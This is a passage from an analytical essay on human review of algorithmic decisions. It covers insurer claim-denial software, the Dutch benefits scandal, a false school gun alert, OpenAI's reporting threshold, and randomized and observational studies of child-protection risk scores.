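Unlike DWP's reviewers, who do not see the risk rating, a Dutch official knew that a family had a high score. She did not know why, so she could not test the grounds for suspicion that the score gave her.

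The missing reasons mattered because the tax authority was using information it should not have used. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority had discriminated for years against parents with dual nationality, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for over 1.4 million people. If officials had known that nationality was affecting how the tax authority treated an application, they could have objected or tried to discount it.

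Better explanations would not have prevented all of the harm. Between 2004 and 2019 the authority stopped the benefits of thousands of families and ordered them to repay what they had received, sometimes for failing to sign a form, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). Some had to sell their homes. An official could have reviewed such a case carefully, correctly found a signature missing, and still ruined the family, because the penalty was so disproportionate to the mistake.

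The data protection authority also criticised the country's highest administrative court for failing to notice the disproportionate effect on people with dual nationality. Judges see one appeal at a time, which makes such a pattern hard to spot. Participants in the American hiring experiment had the same difficulty.

The tax authority stopped using the model in July 2020, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By the end of that year, about 15,000 people had received €30,000 each, while thousands more were waiting for the authorities to assess their cases. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed" (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms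 to collect data*, 2024).

### 300,000 claims in 100 hours

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a system called PxDx to identify claims for treatments that do not match pre-set criteria. Its doctors then reject the claims. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained company documents showing that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

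That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 full-time doctors over the two months. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken her 20 hours at the average speed.

Doctors denied claims in batches, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim does not mean that a doctor looked at each one for that long. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "we literally click and submit" and that 50 denials took about ten seconds, according to the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. A more careful doctor who spent a full minute on a batch of 50 would match the reported average. That might be enough time to check that the rule behind the batch made sense, but not to find out whether any of the 50 patients was an exception.

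Cigna denies the accusations and says it uses the technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. This is a reasonable defence for claims with the wrong code, where a doctor's opinion adds little. But the patients suing Cigna say it denied most of their claims as medically unnecessary, and that its plans promised a medical director would make such decisions.

Plaintiffs have had trouble proving that PxDx was involved. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letter existed for three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, so the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that PxDx had not processed those three plaintiffs' claims.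 The court let all three sue over the denials themselves, but not over the use of PxDx.

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. They and Cigna told the court in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October 2026 to represent other patients, and that Cigna reply in January 2027. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027, so it has yet to decide whether the doctors' review broke Cigna's promises.

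### When software helps to set the date of the review

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is about a slower process. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of the public health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to estimate, from similar past patients, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

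Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had fractured his leg and ankle, received about 19 days of covered rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, as the industry critic Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used software in place of physicians, and that employees had to follow the software's estimates or risk losing their jobs.

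The medical news site STAT reported that managers had set employees a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of their projected length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across patients, an employee could keep one patient longer only by sending others home early.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage, but only about 122 medical directors, who are physicians, can deny it. Coordinators refer a case to a medical director when they cannot establish that care is medically necessary. The company says the directors do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

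Even if all of this is true, the software may affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use it to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies, although the coordinators make the final choice. Suppose Anna and Beth are recovering equally slowly, but nH Predict estimates 15 days for Anna and 25 for Beth. Anna's case will probably come up for review sooner. A medical director who has seen neither estimate may then end Anna's coverage while Beth's continues.

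As Potter explains, the 90% error rate that critics often cite for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and is the share of *appealed* denials that patients got reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

Potter's figures for the whole Medicare Advantage market in 2023 allow a better estimate of how many denials were wrong, though not for nH Predict specifically. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If the appeal decisions were right, at least about 9.6% of all denials were wrong. The true share could be far higher because most patients never appealed, but it is probably below 80% because people with strong cases are more likely to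 appeal.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The increase justifies further investigation, but naviHealth's staff and policies arrived at the same time as the software, so their effects can't be separated using this finding.

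In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the court had dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on how it evaluates and pays coordinators and medical directors. These records could show whether anyone had to meet the 1% target.

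UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. The plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts was 14 October 2026, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage.

### The cancelled gun alert

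Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert, software that scans images from over 7,000 cameras for guns. The district's *Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff immediately review each alert and either validate or cancel it. They notify the police only if they validate it.

On 20 October 2025 the software raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School. According to *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos*, from the news aggregator Particle News, the alert came at 7:04 p.m. and safety staff had cancelled it by 7:06. But the principal, who did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17. More officers arrived at about 7:23. The Baltimore Banner reported that they pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found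 only the Doritos bag.

The reviewers correctly identified the false alarm within two minutes. If it had been a planted test, they would have passed, and an override log would have recorded a success. But their decision did not reach the principal in the 11 minutes that followed.

The school system describes a process with a human in the loop, in which the police are supposed to hear about an alert only after staff validate it. But the principal knew about the alert and could contact an officer herself, so it could reach the police without the reviewers' approval. The schools could close this gap by notifying everyone who saw an alert when staff cancel it, or by withholding alerts from principals until staff validate them. Withholding alerts would delay the response if a student really had a gun, so prompt cancellation notices seem better.

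School officials and Omnilert said the system had worked as designed. The Baltimore Banner reported that the state's inspector general for education found no bias in the alert and concluded that the software had reacted to the student's hand movement rather than to the bag. The inspector general also called for more training, but training the safety staff to recognise guns would not have helped Allen. The schools clarified what principals and school police officers should do about alerts after hours, which comes closer to addressing what went wrong.

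### What OpenAI's threshold decided

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account because its user had described scenes of gun violence. The systems passed the case to staff, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder. Management decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account instead.

In February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself, according to police, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that police confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

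The review was substantive. The employees had enough information to be worried and enough time to argue about it, but not the authority to call the police. The managers who had that authority applied a threshold. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the activity did not show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

The Decoder's wording requires a threat to be both credible and imminent, so OpenAI would not report a user with a believable plan to attack a school in eight months, however convinced its staff were. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes the threshold as a "credible *or* imminent plan", under which OpenAI would report that user. If The Decoder's wording is correct, more deliberation about whether the threat was credible could not have changed the result unless staff also had some sign that an attack was close.

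By banning the account, OpenAI may also have lost a chance to notice such a sign. The attacker later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

This does not show that the threshold was too high. If staff review 1,000 accounts with similarly violent messages and one belongs to a future attacker, reporting them all would alert the police to that person but also give them 999 others to investigate, many of whom may be writing fiction or venting. OpenAI has not said how many such accounts it reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many needless investigations a lower threshold would have caused.

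There is still a good argument for reporting more cases. The police can check whether a person has a weapon or a history of violence, while OpenAI sees only the user's messages. A company that requires strong evidence of danger before it reports anyone is asking its staff to make a judgment that the police are better placed to make. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not reported the account, according to OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*, an opinion piece that relies on CBS News.

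### How often does this happen?

A single case can refute a claim that something cannot happen. Baltimore County's schools can no longer argue that cancelling a false alert will keep the police away. Organisations can also use a detailed case to decide what to check. For example, a hospital could test whether everyone who receives an alert also finds out when a colleague cancels it. Few people would think to check this if they were worried only about careless reviewers.

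Documented cases are nearly useless for estimating how often review fails. News reports of the armed police response in Baltimore County that October evening did not give the number of false alerts safety staff had cancelled before it. If they had cancelled ten, the incident would suggest a terrible system, but if they had cancelled 10,000, it would suggest a fairly reliable one with a fault worth fixing.

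Journalists and inquiries also look for harm, so they rarely investigate a reviewer who prevents it, such as an official who cancels a mistaken debt before sending the letter. Some failures stay hidden too, especially when the victims do not know that software was involved or cannot afford to appeal. It is therefore unclear whether public cases make review look worse or better than it is.

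## How does a triage score decide who gets help, even when a person decides each case?

An organisation can distribute help unfairly even when its reviewers judge every case they see correctly. Suppose that two groups of 100 people, A and B, have equal need, and that a support programme has 60 places. Software ranks all 200 people, and the top 60 are 45 people from group A and 15 from group B. An even split would give each group 30 places, so reviewers would have to move 15 places from A to B. If they overturn 5% of the 60 offers and move all three of those places from A to B, the split is still 42 to 18.

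To reach an even split, reviewers would have to overturn a quarter of the offers, all of them made to people in group A. They would find no reason to do this in the individual files, because the 45 people from group A do need help. If reviewers fill each vacated place with the next person on the list, they will often replace one member of group A with another.

When the number of places is fixed, a ranking with a cut-off allocates them. Staff may decide every case, but other people have already determined most of the outcome by choosing what to predict, where to put the threshold, how to order the queue and what happens if nobody objects.

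### What the score predicts

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. The software scored patients by their predicted health care costs, a stand-in for illness because sick people tend to need more care. Because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

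An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the score predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. The mistake was treating cost as a measure of who needed help.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the programme automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile, and doctors helped to decide only about those from the 55th to the 96th. Roughly the bottom half "never got considered", as one of the researchers put it in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*.

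Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the bias would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stayed the same, about 29% of them would have had to go to different patients, a slightly larger share than in the example with 60 places. Doctors would struggle to notice this because they see one patient at a time, a point Sánchez makes about scores in general.

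When the researchers changed the software's prediction to include the number of chronic illnesses a patient was likely to have, the bias fell by 84%, according to a summary by NIHCM, an American health care research foundation. Later work has focused on finding such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that picked out the least biased of three possible targets using data on only 1,024 patients. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that the developer should have audited the cost target before launch, and that health systems should regularly compare who enrols with who is ill. Health systems would need to keep making this comparison even with a fair ranking, because some patients are harder to contact or trust the hospital less.

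Sometimes no good prediction target exists. Allegheny County wanted its child protection tool to predict the harm a child would suffer if the county did nothing. It had no such data, because it had already investigated about half of the reports, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Deaths and critical injuries were too rare to model. The first version therefore predicted whether someone would report a child again after the county closed a case, and whether a child would enter foster care after an investigation. Both outcomes depend partly on what neighbours, teachers and officials do. A family with suspicious neighbours could look riskier than an equally safe family without them.

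### Where the threshold falls

The county also had to decide which scores should lead to a "mandatory" investigation. It set the threshold to capture as many cases as possible in which maltreatment had killed or critically injured a child. In past data, the mandatory group contained 60 of 123 such cases (49%) and 24% of all reports. A lower threshold would have captured more of these cases and sent investigators to more families.

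Within the mandatory group, 78% of children did not enter foster care within two years. Some of their families may have benefited from an investigation, but the county acknowledges that investigations can harm families. Whether the county struck the right balance depends on values as much as statistics, and a hotline worker who thinks it didn't can only argue about the report she is handling.

Small design choices can also affect which families reach the threshold. The tool scores every child in the home but shows the worker only the highest score, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). A family with four children therefore has more chances of reaching the threshold than a family with one.

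An organisation that dislikes the result of its ranking can improve the software or pay for more places. If the programme in the example grew from 60 places to 120 and the same pattern held, group B would get 30 places, as many as it would get from an even split of the original 60, and nobody in group A would lose a place. Adding places is expensive, but better software costs money too. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two options and concludes that better prediction is not always the more important one.

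Scoring individuals may not be worthwhile. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues, in which targeting individuals works better than giving aid to whole units, such as neighbourhoods, only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. An office with little money and a few very poor neighbourhoods might therefore do better to help everyone in those neighbourhoods.

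### Who goes first

Unlike a cut-off, a queue lets staff eventually reach everyone, but changing its order still makes some people wait longer. Suppose a radiologist has ten scans to read, each taking 30 minutes. Moving the last scan to the front saves that patient four and a half hours and makes each of the other nine wait another half an hour, which also adds up to four and a half hours. The trade is well worth making if the patient moved forward has had a stroke and the others are healthy, but it is a bad one if the software was wrong. The radiologist discovers such an error only after the other patients have already been delayed.

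Triage software can greatly shorten the wait for patients it flags. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding inside the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19. Patients whose condition no software detects may wait longer. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated a queue of brain scans with software for two conditions, a blocked large artery and a subdural haemorrhage (a type of bleeding around the brain). Patients with either condition waited less. Patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, another type of bleeding, waited significantly longer, although the researchers had ranked it as more urgent than the subdural kind.

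Mastrianni and colleagues work for the US Food and Drug Administration, which has cleared more than 87 such products. They used accuracy figures from real products but assumed a single radiologist, which makes the delays as large as they are likely to get. They had no hospital data to check the results against.

Reordering a list has a larger effect than adding a warning to it. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notification cut them by 7.6%. A radiologist has to notice a notification and act on it, but a reordered list takes effect as soon as she opens the next scan.

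Moving up one queue does not help a patient much if another queue follows. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly switched prioritisation on or off each day at five English hospital trusts, covering 93,326 chest X-rays. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. But patients who went on to have a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually comes next, waited a median of 53 days with or without it. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

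The researchers suspect that hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by some of the same team, staff read X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

Triage may also affect how long a reviewer looks at a case. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported on 1,054 chest X-rays, first without AI and then with it. The median time fell from two minutes to 12 seconds for X-rays that the software classed as normal, and from three minutes to just under two for critical ones. In the second round, the radiologists also had a tool that helped write the reports, and they had seen the same X-rays at least four weeks before,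 so the "normal" label probably explains only part of the change.

The radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 47% of cases, so they were not simply approving its reports. But they added a finding it had not flagged in only 3% of cases. There may have been little to add, or 12 seconds may have been too short to find more.

### What happens unless someone objects

Allegheny County now investigates any report that scores above 17 and involves at least one child aged 16 or under, unless a supervisor agrees to close it. The worker sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the score, so she cannot tell an 18 from a 20. The tool recommends closing some low-scoring reports about older children, but staff can investigate them without special approval. Adding an investigation is therefore easier than dropping one, which makes sense if missing a child in danger is worse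 than visiting a family unnecessarily.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool arrived and found that investigations rose mainly among the highest-scoring reports. They think the default was an important reason. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, but the pattern fits their explanation.

The default may have had little effect. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers investigated about as often when the software fault hid a flag, perhaps because they recognised the serious cases from the records. Comparing decisions before and after the launch cannot separate the effect of the default from that of the score, because both were introduced at the same time. The rule changed which decision needed a special reason. It did not add a second reviewer, since supervisors already approved workers' recommendations before the tool existed.

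According to Fogliato and colleagues, staff overrode the default and closed 23% of the reports that met the criteria for a flag. The county documents and reviews these overrides. It is much harder to document cases where a supervisor let the default stand but would have closed the report if she had thought about it.

### The people nobody reviews

In the health programme, patients in the bottom half of the ranking did not appear on the doctors' lists. No doctor refused to help them, so there was no decision to record, question or appeal against, and a log of overrides would not include them.

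Child protection workers make a decision about families with low scores, but those families may never find out. In the county that *Better Together?* studied, staff did not contact many of the families they decided not to investigate, and these families often did not know that anyone had reported them. Hotline workers in Allegheny County did not learn what happened to families, whether or not they had sent an investigator.

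In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children whom California investigators confirmed as victims for the first time from 2014 to 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. This does not prove that staff chose badly. Suppose an agency gets 100,000 reports, investigates 30,000 and closes the rest without investigating. It confirms maltreatment in 6% of the investigated reports, or 1,800. If 3% of the 70,000 closed reports involve children whom the agency later confirms as victims, that is 2,100 more. Most of the victims then come from closed reports, even though the investigated reports were twice as likely to involve a victim.

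The California figure also leaves out children whom nobody reported again. This is an example of "selective labels", where an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the problem using bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can tell whether he would have come back to court, or whether the judge or a risk score was right about him.

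Missing outcomes can also distort the next version of the software. Suppose Northtown and Southtown each have 1,000 benefit claims, and 10% of the claims in each town are fraudulent. Staff using the old score check 80 claims in Northtown and find eight frauds, and check 20 in Southtown and find two. If developers count every unchecked claim as honest, fraud will look four times as common in Northtown, and staff using the new score will again check more claims there.

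Using only the checked claims would fix this example if staff had picked them at random within each town, but it does not work in general. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of case, and all the accepted cases have the same outcome. Retraining on them pushes the model to the most extreme setting it is allowed, because the data contain no cases with a different outcome. DWP's practice of randomly mixing low-risk requests into its reviewers' work helps here because it produces outcomes for people the model would not have flagged.

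### Staff ration too

Decisions made without a score can also be unfair. If 200 people need help and there are 60 places, 140 will go without, whoever chooses. Before Allegheny County had its tool, staff closed 25% of the reports that the tool would have placed in the mandatory group and investigated 24% of those it would have placed in the lowest-risk group. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, staff might consider a father's recent criminal record when deciding about one child and completely ignore it for another. The county also identified 21 children who were killed or critically injured by maltreatment more than 50 days after someone had called about them. Staff had closed ten of those earlier reports.

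The racial gap in investigations also depended on who answered the phone. Some hotline workers investigated Black children's cases far more often than white children's, while others showed a much smaller gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap varied less among the same 29 workers after they began using the tool.

Hospitals without triage software also make some patients wait longer than others. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* reports that the existing system for sorting stomach biopsies in Wales had put six of 40 cancers in the routine queue. The median wait in that queue was 26 working days at the slowest site. In a simulation, software moved all six cancers to the front, but it also raised 23 false cancer alerts among 848 cases.

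A score replaces many inconsistent judgements with a single consistent one. This makes a bias easier to find and correct, as the health programme showed, because researchers can examine one formula instead of interviewing thousands of doctors. But until somebody finds the bias, it affects everyone the software ranks, whereas the biases of individual staff may partly cancel out.

A fair comparison between a score and unaided staff has to select the same number of people by each method and count what happens to those who miss out. It should also use an outcome other than the one the software predicts. Judging Allegheny's tool by foster care placements alone would favour the tool, since developers built it to predict those placements.

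It is hard to judge how well the software would have done, because outcomes are known only for people who were selected. If staff know things that are not in the records, the data may only show a range for the software's performance, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). A precise answer depends on two assumptions. Among people with identical records, selection must be unrelated to how they would have fared, and people with every kind of record must have some chance of selection. A strict cut-off violates the second assumption, because nobody below it is selected. An organisation that allows no exceptions to its cut-off therefore never collects the evidence it needs to check whether the cut-off is in the right place.

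Researchers have some ways around this. When cases reach staff more or less at random, researchers can use the people a lenient decision-maker accepts to learn what happens to those a stricter colleague would have turned away. When nobody can observe the outcome, experts can estimate it. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients whose recovery remains unknown. Because the estimates are guesses, the study evaluates these patients separately from those whose outcomes are certain.

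An organisation can get better evidence by assigning a few places by lottery. The programme with 60 places could reserve three for people further down the list, the same number that reviewers moved by overturning 5% of the offers. Three people with higher scores would lose their places, and the programme would need many rounds to learn much. But it would start to find out how its help affects people it otherwise never selects.

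## Do people in public services get better outcomes when staff use risk scores?

Researchers can also choose at random which cases staff see a score for. Grimon and Mills did this in *Better Together?*, their study of child protection in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The study directly tests whether staff do better with a score than without one. Grimon and Mills could only estimate whether staff with the score also do better than the score alone.

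### A trial in Colorado

Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports of abuse or neglect until they agreed whether to send an investigator. The software gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance of entering foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. Teams could look up the scores for a random half of households, while the screen showed no scores for the rest. They didn't have to use the tool, but they wrote down a score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

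The trial followed 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. It measured how they fared using hospital records, which the software was not built to predict. The group without scores had about 166 injury admissions per 1,000 children. The group with scores had about 34 fewer per 1,000, a 21% reduction, and the overall rate of investigations did not rise.

If the score had no effect, chance would produce a gap in injuries at least that large about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not the way to combine them, and a simple count of the visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). The share of children with the worst hospital records fell strikingly, from about 15 in 1,000 to 6, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that test beforehand. Overall, this is fairly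 good evidence that the score helped, but poor evidence of how much it helped.

For 11% of the children whose scores should have been visible, staff tried to look at the score, but a technical fault had made the tool temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as the group without scores, so the benefit probably came from staff seeing the scores.

Surprisingly, teams investigated almost the same share of children at each risk score whether or not they could see the scores. But teams that saw the scores chose better among children with the same score. Their investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams had no scores, and children whose reports they closed went on to have somewhat fewer hospital visits related to harm.

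Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let teams focus more on the new allegation by reducing the work of piecing together a family's history. The meeting notes fit this explanation. Teams with scores were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely by a similar amount to discuss what was new and what had happened before. Almost all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

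### Estimating what the score would do alone

The trial could not include a group in which the software decided which families to investigate. State law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the score, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse in a family with no history. It also forbids investigating a family just because its score is high.

Grimon and Mills therefore took the children whose scores staff had not seen, ranked them by score, and supposed that the software would select the top 30% for investigation, the same share that staff investigated. This produces four groups.

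| | Staff investigated | Staff closed the report |
|---|---|---|
| **Software would investigate** | Outcome known | Assume that an investigation would have helped, and try different amounts |
| **Software would close** | Assume that the child would have been no worse off without one | Outcome known |

The assumption in the bottom left favours the software, because it means that no child is harmed when the software skips an investigation that staff thought necessary. Even so, staff with the score did slightly better than the software alone, unless an investigation reduces harm by more than one standard deviation, in which case the two did about equally well. That would be a very large effect, about twice the difference in harm between children who enter foster care and those who do not.

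The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation is too confident, because the gap is well within the range of chance. But matching a best-case version of the software is a respectable result for staff. Handing the decision to the software would therefore probably not have improved outcomes much, and quite possibly would have made them worse. The estimate also assumes that an investigation helps every child equally, which is surely wrong, though it is hard to say whether that favours staff or the software.

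A less drastic option is to require an investigation above some score, as Allegheny County does. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports staff closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff didn't have the tool, but 0.1 above when they could see the score. Staff who saw the score had therefore already found most of the children a mandatory rule is meant to catch.

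The results on disparities are much less precise. Only 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-median scores, staff without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a child who was not Black. With the tool, this gap almost disappeared. Some groups in that comparison may have had as few as 23 children. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is distinguishable from zero. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after tracing it to a fault in a statistics command.

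### Scores in the morning only

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States that used a very similar tool. It also compared staff with and without a score, but the two groups differed because of a technical limit rather than a lottery. The county's computer system could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The data contain about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, one for each child in each report. The county introduced the tool in December 2021.

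They report that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of them to an informal assessment, which is less intrusive than a formal investigation. The effects were small, did not extend to high-risk families and faded over time, even as teams consulted the tool more often.

These findings are less reliable than 130,000 records would suggest. The main estimates use only 6,845 of them. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived, but the paper later states that unreliable timestamps made this design impossible. The two sessions also handled different mixes of reports. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of their reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same.

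The pattern also depends on how researchers define exposure to the tool. Haim and Vaithianathan find that investigations fall mostly for low-risk and medium-risk families when they compare cases by whether the team used the score. When they instead compare cases by whether the score was available, investigations of high-risk families rise by 8.5 percentage points relative to the lowest-risk group, and investigations of low-risk families show no special reduction. The second comparison is fairer, because teams chose when to use the score and may have looked it up for unusual cases. Its results contradict the claim that only low-risk families were affected.

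The paper also does not establish whether children were better off. In one analysis, families were about three percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years if the team had used the tool. In another, they were more likely to be reported again within that time, at 56% with the tool and 51% without it.

Similar tools had a clear benefit in one county and little effect in the other, which may seem odd because the counties used them in similar ways. Both used team meetings, and neither gave teams much more than 15 minutes for a typical report. Teams also used the tools about equally often. If no afternoon team ever saw a score, teams in the second county consulted the tool for around three-quarters of morning reports.

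I think the two studies' results most likely differ because they measured different things. Haim and Vaithianathan looked mainly at how often teams investigated families at each level of risk. Those rates hardly changed in Colorado either. The improvement there showed up in hospital records, which Haim and Vaithianathan did not have. If Grimon and Mills had looked only at whether decisions followed the scores, they might have concluded that their tool did almost nothing.

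The fading could still be a real difference. In Colorado, the benefit was about the same for the first three-quarters of the children to enter the trial. It disappeared for the last quarter, but they entered so late that there was little time to observe any hospital visits. It is therefore possible that the effect would have worn off.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied racial disparities in Allegheny County using 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019 in which staff were free to decide. They compared staff before and after the tool was introduced, so the study also tests whether the tool helps staff rather than whether staff improve on it.

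Before staff used the tool, they were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. After they started using it, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the same risk score, the gap narrowed by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, who studied the software fault in the same county, had found no change in the gap up to December 2017. The results may differ because Rittenhouse and colleagues left out families with an open case and followed reports for longer. Their year-by-year estimates are also less encouraging than their average, because the gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived but then widened again. The gap stayed smaller for the highest-scoring reports, which staff investigate by default. This suggests the default did more lasting good than the score, although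 the two arrived together.

The racial gap in how often children were taken from their homes within three months also shrank, by about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly half. To check whether this was part of a wider trend, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared these reports with reports of abuse that the county must investigate by law, where the score played no part in the decision. The gap shrank more for reports where staff used the score, but the evidence is only moderately strong (p < 0.10).

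A narrower gap is good for children only if staff don't miss more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a closed report as a mistake if a child entered foster care within the next six months. These mistakes fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports about white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of reports about Black children.

Mistakes defined this way could have fallen even if staff chose no better than before, because the county may simply have been placing fewer children in foster care. Figures for the reports that the law requires the county to investigate, where the score played no part, imply that placements fell by about a quarter for white children and a fifth for Black children. The share of reports that led to an investigation but no placement also fell slightly, by about 4% for both groups. This is better evidence of improvement, because a general fall in placements would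 have raised that share.

### One judge in Wisconsin

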